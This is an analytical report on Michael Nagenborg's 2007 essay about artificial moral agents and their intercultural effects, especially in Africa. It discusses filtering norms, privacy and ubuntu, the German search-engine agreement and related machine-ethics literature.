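# Michael Nagenborg's "Artificial moral agents: an intercultural perspective" (2007)

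## What is the essay, and why was it written for a volume on Africa?

In *Artificial moral agents*, the German philosopher Michael Nagenborg asks how software that follows moral norms might affect cultures other than the ones that build it. The six-page essay appeared in September 2007 in volume 7 of the *International Review of Information Ethics*, a volume devoted to Africa.

Nagenborg wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Karlsruhe on privacy and information technology. According to his 4TU.Ethics profile, he belonged to a research centre for security ethics in Tübingen from 2007 to 2013. He is now at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, where he works on cities, technology and how people understand themselves.

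The essay draws on two fields, information ethics and machine ethics. Information ethics studies the moral questions that arise when people produce, store, distribute and look for knowledge. Its intercultural branch, in the narrow sense defined by Capurro (2008) in *Intercultural Information Ethics*, studies how information technology affects different cultures and how different traditions understand the same issue. Privacy is a common example, since people who think of themselves first as members of a community may not value it the way a German data protection officer does. Machine ethics tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Nagenborg complains, fairly, that hardly anyone had asked about the intercultural side of such machines, though a 2005 Oxford conference had brought the two subjects together, with both agents and "new cultural perspectives" in its title.

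Writers on machine ethics mostly had robots in mind, but Nagenborg prefers software agents, partly because some robots look human and people are tempted to take them for persons. An ordinary program is a tool that someone has to start. A software agent is a program to which a person delegates a task and which decides for itself when and how to do it. For instance, it might watch the web for news on a subject and notify the person when it finds something.

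Nagenborg uses "artificial moral agent" in a deliberately modest sense, for an agent that works under norms people regard as moral, such as a search service that keeps pornography out of its results. Agents of any kind could widen or narrow the gap between information-rich and information-poor countries, so they belong on the agenda of intercultural information ethics. Some moral agents cannot change their norms. These can be criticized as digital imperialism, since somebody has to choose the norms and most developers live in rich countries. Others learn norms from their users. They could adapt to an African user as well as to a European one, but then it is hard to say what makes them moral and not merely good at learning. Nagenborg thinks this difficulty is a good starting point for a dialogue between cultures, in which African philosophy has much to contribute and Africa is more than a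 victim of Western technology. He does not settle whether the agents should carry universal, Western or African values, and he does not argue against building them.

### The Pretoria conference

Volume 7 has an African theme because it consists entirely of the proceedings of the first African Information Ethics Conference, as the journal's editors explain in *On IRIE Vol. 7* (2007). The conference brought some 80 policy makers and academics to Pretoria from February 5 to 7, 2007. UNESCO was its patron, and the South African government paid for it.

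The idea went back to a symposium on the internet and culture in Karlsruhe in October 2004, which Rafael Capurro, a philosopher in Stuttgart and one of the founders of the field, described in his Pretoria keynote. Some fifty scientists came from all over the world. In *Information Ethics for and from Africa*, Capurro (2007) names three Africans among them: Johannes Britz from South Africa, Willy Jackson from Cameroon and Issiaka Mandé from Burkina Faso. Jackson and Mandé lived in Paris. Many African scholars had no money to travel, and the organisers had never heard of some of the others. Nagenborg relies on these three scholars in the part of his essay about access to information, and he cites few other African scholars anywhere in the text.

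Capurro's title distinguishes between information ethics *for* Africa and information ethics *from* Africa. The first covers how the new technology affects the continent's poverty, schooling and economies. The second covers what African thought can contribute to the subject, above all ubuntu, the idea that a person is a person through relations with others. Little work of the second kind existed yet. Capurro had looked through *Philosophy from Africa*, a comprehensive reader written mostly by Africans, and found neither "information" nor "communication" in the index. The middle part of Nagenborg's essay is ethics for Africa, and he turns to what might come from Africa only on his last page.

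It is unclear whether Nagenborg presented the essay in Pretoria. The programme in Capurro (2010), in *Information Ethics in Africa*, names the keynote speakers and discussion group leaders, and he is not among them, though he may have taken part in some other way. The printed text is later than the meeting, since he gives July 8, 2007 as the day he consulted his web sources. The essay does fit the programme, whose discussion themes included exclusion from the internet, privacy and security, and "information imperialism". In 2009 the organisers reprinted it as chapter 13 of their *Africa Reader on Information Ethics*.

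### Why agents matter to Africa

Nagenborg wants to show that agents are a fit subject for intercultural information ethics. To do so, he needs to show only that they could plausibly do good or harm in poor countries, and he does not estimate how much of either to expect. This part of the essay also applies to agents without moral norms, since a wholly amoral search assistant would raise the same issues.

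Nagenborg starts from a passage by Jackson and Mandé, who write that only a minority profits from information technology and that this deepens inequality between nations and within them. Agents are meant to relieve information overload by filtering and arranging what is on the internet to suit each user. People who have a great deal of information are the ones who complain of overload, so Nagenborg expects them to be the likelier users. Internet access was already unequal. Britz (2007), in *A critical analysis of information poverty from a social justice perspective*, gives the share of people with access in 2004 as 68 percent in Sweden, 7 percent in South Africa and 1.6 percent in Kenya.

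So far this is the familiar digital divide, in which the rich get a useful tool first. But Nagenborg also argues that if enough readers come to the internet through agents, its content will become less structured for people and more accessible to software, and not having an agent will itself become a barrier. For example, a ministry that used to publish crop prices on a page anyone could read might start publishing them only as a data feed. A farmer without an agent would then lose access to the prices, even though the farmer's own equipment and skill had not changed.

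That would happen only if publishers neglected the human-readable version. If they merely add a second version for machines, nobody is worse off. Nagenborg gives no evidence that they would neglect it, and he hedges the prediction with "may" and "probably". A page later he offers a remedy when he hopes that online services will come with built-in agents, cheaply or for free. If they do, and if the agents speak the user's language, the barrier mostly disappears. Much of the possible disagreement with him about access is about what agents will cost and which users their makers will choose to serve.

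Nagenborg also discusses surveillance, where Africans appear as the people whom agents watch. He remarks that the subject is unpleasant for him as a European author. He notes that critics already spoke of a "panoptical fortress of Europe", and that surveillance extends beyond the citizens of rich countries to anyone who intends to migrate there, with or without permission. He mentions the SGR-A1, a robotic security system from Samsung Techwin, as a small, visible part of this surveillance. Most of it, in his view, consists of digital borders that restrict the movement of people and information.

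The argument is thin here. Nagenborg relies on research about European databases of irregular migrants, but by his own account a database is not an agent, because it does not decide when or how to act. He describes no border system that does, so he is making a reasonable guess about where such systems were heading. The guess still matters to his case because it concerns a harm that cheaper agents would not reduce. Having a free assistant on the phone would not make a would-be migrant any less visible to border authorities.

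The hopeful part of Nagenborg's case starts with the mobile phone. If artificial agents are to be partners, people should be able to talk to them, and a spoken interface could serve people who cannot read. Computers were rare in much of Africa, where landlines were poor and electricity unreliable, but mobile phones were already common. Nagenborg also cites a case study by the phone company Vodafone, which found that rural communities sent far fewer text messages because of illiteracy and the many indigenous languages. According to the study, anything else that depends on the written word, including the internet, would face the same problem.

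Nagenborg wants people to be able to use speech both to get information and to create it, so that others can find more material on Africa by Africans. In a footnote, he adds that the right to communicate includes the right to read and write, which suggests that he does not see talking machines as a substitute for schools.

### The limits he takes from Johannes Britz

Nagenborg tempers these hopes with three limits on what the internet can do for the poor, which he calls the "FedEx", "Tower of Babel" and "House on Sand" factors. He credits them to "Britz 2007", but his reference list omits Britz. The source is almost certainly Britz's chapter "The Internet: The Missing Link Between the Information Rich and the Information Poor?" in *Localizing the Internet*, the book that came out of the Karlsruhe symposium. Nagenborg lists two other chapters from it.

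Capurro (2007) summarises the chapter in *The Promising Field of Intercultural Information Ethics*, his introduction to the book. Britz regards a society as information-poor when it lacks the skills, abilities or material means to obtain, interpret and apply information. The internet might help, since it can spread education and essential information at almost no cost. But it cannot deliver physical products, it is an unstable medium, and the diversity of languages and cultures limits it. Capurro does not use the nicknames, so matching them to these limits takes a little inference.

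FedEx stands for delivery. In his doctoral thesis, which covers the same ground at length, Britz points out that nobody can send medicine or a stove as an e-mail attachment. A rural health worker may read about preventing polio and still have no road, vehicle or working refrigerator for the vaccine. A software agent doesn't solve these problems. It might make things slightly worse by raising expectations that nobody can meet. Britz warns of such expectations too, as when a town tells people about services it can't provide.

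The Tower of Babel is the language problem, which for Britz involves more than vocabulary. A well-educated society with good connections can still count as information-poor if its members do not understand English, because they cannot read most of what is online. But he also describes an educated New Yorker in a remote part of Asia, who would struggle to understand what people there say and the symbols they use. By that reasoning, an agent that speaks Wolof or Zulu but fetches material written for Americans has solved only part of the problem. Nagenborg seems to accept this, since he mentions Babel directly after his hopes for speech, as a reason not to be too optimistic.

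House on Sand is the hardest factor to interpret. It presumably matches the "unstable medium" in Capurro's summary. Nagenborg cites the same page of Britz for this factor and for the remark that there is "more information 'out there', but less meaning", so the sand may well stand for the content itself. Britz's thesis supports that reading, since it quotes a complaint by the international library federation IFLA that much of the free material on the internet is inaccurate or out of date.

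Nagenborg thinks agents could help most with this limit, by finding relevant information more quickly, provided they do not need expensive hardware. But relevant information can be unreliable, and an agent that quickly finds an outdated page on malaria treatment has not helped anyone. People also need some idea of what to search for before they can delegate a search, and Britz counts not knowing what one does not know among the worst forms of information poverty. An agent that volunteers information might avoid this problem. Nagenborg's definition allows for agents that act unprompted, but he does not make the connection.

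Four years later, Britz returned to the subject with Marlene Holmner, a colleague at the University of Pretoria. *The Road Less Travelled* (Holmner and Britz, 2011) reports that Africa had been the first continent where mobile phones outnumbered landlines, so Nagenborg's emphasis on the telephone looked justified. New undersea cables had also begun to carry the continent's internet traffic. Only six African countries had been online up to 1995, but nearly all of them were by 2002. The condition about cost had not been fully met, since broadband was still expensive and access uneven. The FedEx problem also remained. In Holmner and Britz's example, a doctor in rural Namibia finds the right treatment online but cannot get the medicine to the clinic in time.

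## What does Nagenborg count as an artificial moral agent, and how does this fit early machine ethics?

Nagenborg builds his definition in stages and concentrates on the word "agent". He starts from the ordinary program, which developers design as a tool, and contrasts it with the agent, which they design as a partner. He avoids asking what an agent is in general because people and animals are agents too, and a reader who starts from them will soon picture an artificial human. He stresses "designed ... as" because people can argue at length about whether a finished product is an agent or just a program, and he thinks the two categories help most while someone is still developing the software.

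A partner takes over tasks that its user could have done alone with enough time, and it may pass part of the job on to other agents or people. Nagenborg calls such software autonomous, but he warns philosophers against reading too much into the word. In Kant's ethics, an autonomous person gives herself the moral law, and Kant links this capacity to human dignity. In software, autonomy means only that the agent can finish a task without direct human interference.

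Software that returned random pages would pass that test, but Nagenborg also requires some norms or values to guide the agent. He recalls a distinction between a "free chooser", who does whatever he likes, and an autonomous person, who thinks about what she is doing and chooses for reasons. He does not claim that an agent reasons like an autonomous person. It needs norms or values because its user expects better than the random results a free chooser might produce. An agent that searches for scientific literature, for instance, should leave out documents that plainly fall short of scientific standards.

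Nagenborg counts an artificial agent as an artificial moral agent (AMA) if people regard its norms as moral. His example is a web bot that leaves out pornography and propaganda unless someone explicitly asks for them. If the bot's only norm concerned the quality of footnotes, it would be an ordinary agent.

Nagenborg does not name his two types of AMA, so this report calls the type that cannot change its norms a "fixed-rule agent" and the type that can an "adaptive agent". His example of a fixed-rule agent is the policeman in the film *RoboCop*, who cannot override his prime directives. In a footnote on the adaptive type, he remarks that "autonomous" can be translated as giving oneself one's own law, so one might expect an agent to make some of its own rules. This meaning is close to the Kantian sense he has just set aside.

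The web bot is not adaptive, even though its user can switch the filter off, because its norm is "leave this out unless asked" and asking does not change that norm. Nagenborg is less careful when he writes that fixed-rule agents are unable to do "bad things". They cannot rewrite their rules, but they can still do harm by following them, as when a filter's rule against pornography also removes pages about breast cancer.

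### What the definition lets in

The definition is convenient because we can tell whether the web bot is an AMA by looking at what the bot leaves out and what people think of the norm behind those omissions, without having to settle whether it has a mind, feelings or free will.

Almost any content filter may therefore qualify as an artificial moral agent (AMA). A school network's list of banned sites, for example, runs unattended and is based on moral norms. Nagenborg does not himself keep to the distinction between tools and partners that could exclude such a list. He counts the German versions of the big search engines as AMAs, partly because nobody can foresee their results and partly because a service like Google Alerts acts without the user's direct control. He is not concerned with how much autonomy they have. He is judging finished products here, and he says tools and partners are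 harder to tell apart in such cases. Unforeseeable results are also what an agent that chooses freely would produce.

Later writers on machine ethics require more of an artificial moral agent (AMA). In Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor separates implicit ethical agents, whose makers have built good behaviour into the hardware or program, from explicit ones, which can process ethical information about varied situations and work out what to do. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, repeat his example of a cash machine, which pays out the right sum without any representation of honesty. They reserve the term "AMA" for explicit agents and for agents that also have consciousness and free will. By that standard, the web bot is an implicit agent like the cash machine, and not an AMA.

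Nagenborg's undemanding definition of an artificial moral agent causes few problems for his purpose. He wants to know what happens when software brings one society's moral norms into another, and a crude filter with a hundred million users can spread those norms more widely than a sophisticated robot nurse in a single hospital.

A harder problem is who decides which norms are moral. Nagenborg writes "we as human beings", as though everyone agreed. Suppose a recipe agent leaves out pork. If one user sees this as a religious duty and another as a matter of taste, the same software would be an AMA for the first user but not for the second. Nagenborg does not draw this conclusion, though it fits his intercultural subject well.

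### What he owes to "Why Machine Ethics?"

Nagenborg's main source on machine ethics is a short article in an engineering magazine by Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, both Americans, and Iva Smit, a consultant in the Netherlands. He cites it under three names, once as "Colin et al.", so a reader could easily mistake it for three works.

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, begin with driverless trains, which were already running in Copenhagen and at many airports. Hundreds of engineers may work on separate components of such a machine, and no one person or group fully understands how the whole will respond to new circumstances. The designers therefore cannot settle every case in advance, and the machine will need its own "ethical subroutines", a phrase borrowed from *Star Trek*. In another example, a credit card company's computer blocked Allen's card when he tried to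 buy fuel almost 2,000 miles from home. Allen, Wallach and Smit grant that this mattered little morally, but ask how people would feel if an automated medical system denied someone a life-saving operation.

Nagenborg's modest claims about agency have a precedent in the work of Allen and his co-authors. They postpone the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical, and want only to get artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents. They disagree among themselves about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but argue that the engineering can go ahead regardless.

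But Nagenborg uses their phrase "ethical subroutine" for something weaker. They want machines that are "capable of assessing the ethical acceptability of the options they face". He applies the phrase to a search engine that drops links to banned documents, which it can do without assessing anything. They also question the phrase themselves, warning that lines of code may be unable to represent ethical knowledge and that how far code can do so depends on what that knowledge consists of. Nagenborg does not mention these doubts.

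Others had asked whose morality such machines would follow before Nagenborg did. Allen and colleagues tell designers to consider "whose values, or what values, they implement". They observe that people disagree considerably about morals, and they leave open how an AMA should accommodate this disagreement. In a December 2006 lecture, Wallach (2007) lists "Whose morality or what morality" among the basic questions of the field.

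Nagenborg adds geography and power to the discussion. Allen and his co-authors treat moral disagreement as a problem that has occupied theologians and philosophers for centuries, and they propose a dialogue among philosophers, engineers, lawyers and psychologists. But a company in a rich country, unlike a philosopher in a debate, can more or less impose its view of privacy on millions of people elsewhere through their phones, and those people had no part in the dialogue. Their article also lists things that AMAs should do, such as honouring privacy and protecting individual liberty, without asking whether everybody wants them. Nagenborg takes privacy from that list and asks how an agent built to protect it would affect a more community-minded culture. He also says that developers had taken first steps toward such agents, but the page he cites says only that they ought to exist.

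### How Sullins asks a different question

Nine months before Nagenborg's essay, the same journal published a much bolder account of machine morality. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) holds that a robot can be a real moral agent without being a person, provided that it meets three conditions. It must be free of direct control by any other agent, its behaviour must be so complex that we have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm, and we must be able to make sense of what it does only by supposing that it has a responsibility to someone. The intentions and beliefs may be merely apparent. A robot nurse that behaved as though it had a duty to its patients would qualify, although Sullins concedes that nobody was yet offering one.

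Nagenborg and Sullins both use "autonomous" in the engineer's sense and avoid the problem of consciousness, so the web bot passes Sullins's first test, autonomy. It fails the others because one can explain everything it does from its list of forbidden material, without supposing that it has good intentions or responsibilities to anyone. Sullins says that his argument extends to software bots, but he has more capable ones in mind.

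The two accounts differ because Sullins and Nagenborg use the word "moral" for different purposes. Sullins sets a demanding test because he is deciding what people owe to machines, and a robot that meets all his conditions has rights as well as responsibilities. Nagenborg is interested in how a machine's norms affect people, and nothing in his definition implies that anyone owes the web bot anything. He comes near Sullins's question only in his last sentence, when he asks what is "truly a moral agent and not just a learning agent".

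### Where norms come from and who can change them

Nagenborg's two types resemble a better-known division in machine ethics. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) distinguishes top-down, bottom-up and hybrid strategies for making machines behave morally. A top-down designer writes a moral theory or a code into the system. Wallach's examples in his lecture include utilitarianism, the Ten Commandments and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He points out that rules conflict and that a machine may lack the knowledge of people and consequences it needs to apply them. Wallach describes bottom-up approaches as inspired by evolution, child development and theories of learning. In these approaches, the machine acquires its standards through something like experience.

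Allen and his co-authors classify systems as top-down or bottom-up by where their norms come from, while Nagenborg classifies agents as fixed-rule or adaptive by whether they can change their norms afterwards. These distinctions are independent. Suppose engineers train a filter on pictures that reviewers have marked as decent or indecent, then freeze it before release. The filter is bottom-up because its norms came from examples, but it is also a fixed-rule agent because it cannot change them in use. An agent could also start from a written principle about its users' welfare and keep revising the rules it derives from that principle, which would make it top-down and adaptive.

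The frozen filter is relevant to Nagenborg's worry about digital imperialism. Its makers chose the pictures and the reviewers, so it would impose their idea of decency on an African user, even though nobody wrote its norms down and the makers might say in good faith that they had imposed nothing. The user would find those norms harder to argue with because there is no rule to read.

His own division is not entirely clear either. A company may be able to change a norm overnight with an update even if the agent cannot, so the norm is "fixed" for the agent and usually for the user, but not for the company. Formosa and Ryan also describe a design for military robots by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, in which the rules of war constrain the robot and a further module can make the constraints stricter, but not looser, based on the results of the robot's actions. Such a robot can change its norms in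 only one direction, so it does not clearly fit either of Nagenborg's two types.

### Obeying norms and setting them

Nagenborg returned to machine ethics in *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe* (2008), a paper on European law that he wrote with Capurro, Jutta Weber and Christoph Pingel for an EU research project. His 2007 essay already lists it as in print. Nagenborg and his co-authors complain that people discuss machine ethics only partly and through spectacular cases. They quote the case that opens "Why Machine Ethics?", in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless the driver steers it onto a track where it will kill one. They think this case doesn't help in drafting regulations, because the law should first require every possible step to keep the situation from arising.

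Nagenborg and colleagues base their legal argument on a ruling of February 15, 2006, in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court overturned a section of the Air Security Act that allowed the state to shoot down an aircraft about to be used as a weapon. The court reasoned that a state that kills innocent passengers to save others treats them as objects and violates their dignity. They conclude from this that no law can establish as a principle that a few may be sacrificed for many, or many for a few.

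The demand for prevention is sensible, but it does not resolve the case, because brakes can still fail. The train will then go down one track or the other, even if nobody is allowed to write a rule about sacrifice. Formosa and Ryan likewise argue that better engineering makes such emergencies rarer for self-driving cars, but that the car still has to do something in those that remain.

The four authors still favour using machines' capacity to follow norms, especially where it protects people. They mention American court decisions of 1975 and 1981 by which a pilot who fails to use the autopilot in a crisis may count as negligent. But they insist that responsibility stays with people, and point to German law, which holds the keeper responsible when a badly supervised dog causes a road accident. Sullins, by contrast, thinks a guide dog shares the moral praise with its trainer, and that some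 robots are more like the dog than like a hammer.

Their most useful remark is that conforming to the law is different from setting appropriate norms, so an agent can follow a rule perfectly even if the rule is wrong. This is the whole difficulty with fixed-rule agents in the 2007 essay, though Nagenborg does not state it as clearly there.

The two texts are in tension over where the norms should come from. The joint paper takes the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as the appropriate frame and quotes its preamble on the "indivisible, universal values of human dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity". In the essay, Nagenborg puts "universal values" in quotation marks and asks whether AMAs will follow them or specific Western or African concepts. Much of the tension goes away because the joint paper is about law in Europe, where the Charter is an obvious place to start whatever people elsewhere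 think of it. Some tension remains because the joint paper also raises the possibility that machines should have to protect privacy by design, as they already have to protect their users from injury. A manufacturer that built such machines for Europe would probably sell them abroad too, and then Nagenborg's question about privacy in other cultures would apply to his own proposal.

### Should anyone build such agents?

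Neither text contains an argument against building AMAs, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) make one in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They examine the reasons that machine ethicists had given for the project and find all of them inadequate. They grant that machines will work in morally charged settings, but point out that therapy dogs do too, without being expected to reason about ethics. They argue that designers can prevent harm by building safe machines, just as they put sensors on lift doors and guards on lawn mowers, and that a system too complex to predict can be restricted in where it operates. They also object that the claim that machines would be better moral reasoners than people presupposes a standard of moral truth that philosophers do not have. They recommend a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, and would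 rather call the useful ones "safe robots".

Formosa and Ryan answer them point by point. They agree that a toaster needs no morals, but they call the choice between safe and moral machines a "false dichotomy". A robot nurse with too little medicine for its patients must weigh one person's safety against another's, and a care robot whose patient refuses a pill must weigh safety against the patient's right to decide. A robot that is merely safe will avoid pushing anyone into a river but will not pull anyone out. When no human can decide in time, they want some machines to be able to decide on moral grounds.

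Formosa and Ryan seem to me to have the stronger argument on this narrow point, because "make it safe" is not a usable instruction when one person's safety conflicts with another's. That doesn't show that a machine would weigh such conflicts well, and Formosa and Ryan also ask for caution with military and care robots.

This dispute does not apply to most of what Nagenborg calls an AMA. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the term for robots that reason morally without a human's input at the time, which the web bot does not do. They could call it a safe search service and have no objection to it. Nagenborg's question would still apply under that name, because somebody has to decide what counts as safe for whom, and people in different countries will not all agree about nudity or blasphemy.

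Formosa and Ryan's reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins is also least helpful to Nagenborg on moral disagreement. They say that people agree on a good deal, such as that killing for fun is wrong, and that there is broad consensus on the rules of war and on medical ethics. In their view, the remaining disputes, including whether users, manufacturers or regulators should choose a machine's ethical settings, are about how to build AMAs, not whether to build them. Nagenborg could accept that, but his examples are pornography, propaganda and privacy, where there is much less consensus, and for a user in a country that builds few such systems, who chooses the settings is most of the problem.

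The essay has received little attention in this debate. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins list it in a footnote among seven works they recommend for a detailed discussion of AMAs, but they do not discuss it. They report another philosopher's argument that no ethical theory could win universal agreement, and they remark that not everyone would approve of a self-driving car that killed its one passenger to save five others. But they do not connect such moral disagreement with differences between cultures. Formosa and Ryan do not cite Nagenborg.

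## Whose morality does a machine with fixed rules enforce?

Nagenborg's argument about fixed-rule agents, which cannot change their own norms, starts from an existing complaint that Western designers build their values into internet communication software without noticing. He cites a chapter on this by Charles Ess, an American philosopher of computing and culture, in the book from the Karlsruhe symposium. Designers of artificial moral agents (AMAs) go further by building in norms on purpose. Nagenborg therefore wants people to ask what kind of morality these agents will foster, and whether "universal values" or specific Western or African concepts will guide them.

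Choosing norms deliberately is in some ways an improvement. Allen and colleagues welcome the new attention to values that engineers had built in unconsciously. People can also ask whoever chose a norm for their reasons, though that person can no longer call the norm's effects in other countries accidental.

Nagenborg does not define "digital imperialism", but his source on search engines contains a good example. In 2004 Google agreed with five big libraries to digitise 15 million books and documents. Neuberger (2005), in *Funktionen, Probleme und Regulierung von Suchmaschinen im Internet*, reports that critics, especially in France, feared cultural inequality if most of the books were in English. The complaint was about the scale of one company's choice, since nobody had to read the books. More troublingly, a fixed-rule agent can also withhold material, and its users may never find out.

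### RoboCop's fourth directive

Nagenborg uses RoboCop as his example of an agent that cannot do "bad things", but he doesn't mention the film's best-known twist, a secret fourth directive that prevents RoboCop from acting against senior executives of the company that built him. The other three directives are to serve the public trust, protect the innocent and uphold the law. When RoboCop tries to arrest an executive, his body shuts down. He can act only after the head of the company fires the man.

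RoboCop therefore enforces his manufacturer's interests as well as the public's morality, without the public knowing. This fits Nagenborg's question about whose norms an agent follows better than it fits his claim about bad things, which holds only if the agent is judged by its encoded norms and applies them correctly.

Allen and colleagues say that a machine working from a set of constraints has a "bounded morality". It behaves inoffensively as long as every situation fits the constraints its designers predicted. A machine moved to another culture can easily leave those bounds, since a designer in Munich can probably predict what German users will ask for but may know little about users in Ghana.

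### The search engines' agreement

Nagenborg's first case concerns search engines in Germany, a subject he knew well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Search Engines and Ethics* cites him as one of the few philosophers who had written about search engines. German law prohibits giving minors access to certain harmful material and bans the distribution of some documents altogether. Search engines threatened to undermine these rules, and in February 2005 the major ones founded a self-regulatory body within the FSM, a voluntary association of German multimedia companies. Palzer's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring Body for Search Engine Providers* (2005) lists Google, Lycos, MSN Deutschland, Yahoo, T-Online and T-Info among the founders. EDRi's *Search engines voluntarily block harmful content in Germany* (2005) also includes AOL Germany.

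The companies promised not to display web addresses that were on a list kept by the Bundesprüfstelle für jugendgefährdende Medien (BPjM), the federal office that classifies media as harmful to young people. The office listed material that tended to endanger a child's development into a responsible and self-reliant person, including indecent, extremely violent and racist material.

Nagenborg describes the agreement as covering documents banned in other media. But the office drew up its list to protect minors, and the search engines hid the listed pages from German adults as well. A norm about children easily becomes a rule for everyone when software cannot tell whether a user is an adult. EDRi pointed out that adults who did not want this protection seemed to have no legal recourse, because the agreement was voluntary. Users could complain about gaps in the filter but not about pages the office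 had listed wrongly.

The case is an odd example of digital imperialism, because the norm was local and several of the companies were American. Germany had a large market and an office that could supply a list, and foreign companies adapted to the German norm. A small, poor country might make the same request without success. Adapting to local norms has also drawn criticism. Google already showed different results in different countries, and Neuberger reports complaints that it did so opaquely and gave in too quickly to political pressure.

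Nagenborg concedes that filtering in accordance with German law might be "acceptable and even desirable" from an African perspective. He gives no evidence, but the concession is important because it separates a norm's origin from whether people elsewhere can accept it. He also thinks that, from an intercultural perspective, the effect of such censorship on other cultures matters more than whether it is ethical. These two questions are hard to keep apart, because a government that copied the German filter would also have no procedure for wrongly listed pages.

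The companies did not want to be moral agents. In FSM's *Stellungnahme der Suchmaschinenbetreiber* (2009), a statement to a committee of the German parliament, they described themselves as purely technical service providers. They complained that the liability rules forced them to judge other people's pages, often without knowing the facts, and they wanted courts or public authorities to order removals instead. They still defended the 2005 agreement, under which they applied a list that a public office had drawn up.

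Applying a list was also less reliable than Nagenborg's remark about "bad things" suggests. *Youth protection body publishes report on search engine filter mechanisms* (Henrich, 2020) describes a test of Google and Bing with 28 concepts connected with Islam, right-wing extremism, violence, self-harm and pornography. With the safety settings on, both engines filtered pornography well but left results on violence, self-harm and extremism unchanged. Bing also displayed addresses from the federal list, although it had agreed not to, and removed them only after someone notified it.

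### Privacy, ubuntu and a sick neighbour

Nagenborg's second case is an agent that protects privacy. In the article he cites, Allen and colleagues mention in passing an experimental learning model for applying informed consent, which is the closest example there to a working agent of this kind.

Nagenborg bases the worry that such an agent might not suit a more community-minded culture on a 2005 conference paper by Hanno Olinger, Johannes Britz and Martin Olivier about ubuntu and South Africa's planned privacy bill. In *Western privacy and/or Ubuntu?*, Olinger, Britz and Olivier (2007) make the argument at length. They found no explicit mention of privacy in the writings on ubuntu they reviewed. They infer that a community that prizes openness would see privacy as secrecy, a sign that someone has something to hide.

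Suppose a woman in a village falls ill, and her neighbours ask the health assistant on her phone what is wrong with her so they can organise meals and a lift to the clinic. If privacy means control over one's own information, the assistant should refuse, since she has not agreed to tell them. But if the village takes seriously a proverb that Olinger and colleagues quote, "The sickness of the eye is the sickness of the nose", then her illness is her neighbours' problem too, and by refusing, the assistant keeps them from doing their duty.

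The obvious compromise is for the assistant to ask her. This would often work, but it isn't neutral between the two views because it treats the decision as hers alone. Olinger and colleagues say that under ubuntu people cannot really order their lives without the consent of family, clan and community. If she is unconscious, the assistant needs a default that somebody has chosen in advance. She might have HIV and a good reason to fear gossip, or she might go without food because nobody knew she needed help.

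Olinger and colleagues, Nagenborg's source, also report that villagers in KwaZulu-Natal who do well in the city keep quiet about it because success attracts envy, so their work does not support a simple contrast between Western privacy and African openness. They concluded that the European Union's Data Protection Directive would shape the South African bill more than ubuntu would. The directive restricted the transfer of Europeans' data to countries without adequate protection. This put South Africa's trade at stake, so the pressure to adopt a European idea of privacy came through trade law rather than software agents. Ntlatywa, in *South Africa's privacy laws are evolving*, dates the resulting act to 2013 and its full enforcement to 2021.

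South Africans had their own reasons to want the law, so it would be too quick to call this imperialism. In June 2004 newspapers reported that the Post Office would sell names, identity numbers, addresses and telephone numbers from its national database, and the people concerned had no legal way to stop it. They needed protection from a large institution, while ubuntu, as Olinger and colleagues describe it, is mostly about people who know one another. A privacy agent could therefore consistently share the sick woman's condition with her neighbours and hide it from an insurer. Its designer would have to consider who is asking and why, as well as how much to reveal.

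The Future of Privacy Forum's *Looking Back to Forge Ahead* criticizes this literature more generally, arguing that scholars who took the European or American concept of privacy as their implicit standard concluded that Africa had largely lacked a need for privacy. The criticism applies at least partly to Olinger and colleagues. They looked for a right to privacy in texts about ubuntu and were struck by its absence, but people can have firm customs about what to tell whom without having a word for them.

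### Do the values have to be universal or local?

One reply to Nagenborg is that some norms are universal, so it matters little who encodes them. The World Summit on the Information Society's 2003 Geneva Declaration, which Capurro quotes in his Pretoria keynote, gives this some support. It calls for respect for personal privacy and for measures against racism and child abuse, so it covers both of Nagenborg's cases. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, promised to do everything possible to implement the summit's outcomes.

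But the declaration does not specify whether a neighbour who asks about a sick woman violates her privacy, and whoever programs a fixed-rule agent has to decide. Governments that agree on the word "privacy" can therefore still want software with different rules.

In *Cybernetic Pluralism in an Emerging Global Information and Computing Ethics*, published in the same volume as Nagenborg's essay, Ess (2007) defends ethical pluralism, the view that cultures can share a norm but interpret and apply it differently. He rejects the choice between universal and local values. He compares ideas of privacy in the United States, Germany, Hong Kong and China, and sees similarities between this pluralism and African thought. On his view, the village and the privacy lawyer may both care about the sick woman's dignity but disagree about what it requires.

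Ess is probably right that Nagenborg's list of options is too rigid, but Ess's own solution is difficult to program. It depends on what Aristotle called *phronesis*, the practical judgment a person uses to see how a shared norm applies in particular circumstances. Ess compares it to the skill of a ship's pilot, who notices errors and corrects them. A fixed-rule agent has no such skill, so somebody must exercise the judgment beforehand and encode the result, and who that should be is still an open question.

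Ess offers one practical example, the open-source software of the activist news network Indymedia. Local groups can modify it to suit their own understanding of free speech and open access. An AMA could work the same way, with norms that the community running it can change but the agent cannot. The community would need programmers, though, and would have to settle its own disagreements first.

Those disagreements may be large, since "African values" are diverse. Capurro's survey of African philosophy covers ancient Egypt, Islamic thinkers, socialism, feminism and philosophers who defend universal theories. He also cites a remark by Olinger, Britz and Olivier (2005) that many people in southern Africa practise ubuntu in the countryside and Western values in the city. The same user might want different settings in each place. Olinger and colleagues add that politicians and academics have taught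 many South Africans ubuntu as an abstract ideal. An agent with "African" norms could therefore impose the views of an elite in Pretoria on a village that had no say in them. Nagenborg's question about who decides applies within Africa as well as between Africa and the West.

Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, describes a harm that could occur even if everyone accepted the encoded norms. He imagines a "moral calculator" available to everyone and meant to help people think about moral questions. Because the economy rewards productivity, people accept the calculator's answers without scrutiny, which saves the most time. An early calculator would handle only a limited range of moral arguments, so people who relied on it would gradually use fewer arguments themselves. In another thought experiment, software copies a person's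 moral views to save them time, which puts people who cannot afford a copy at a disadvantage.

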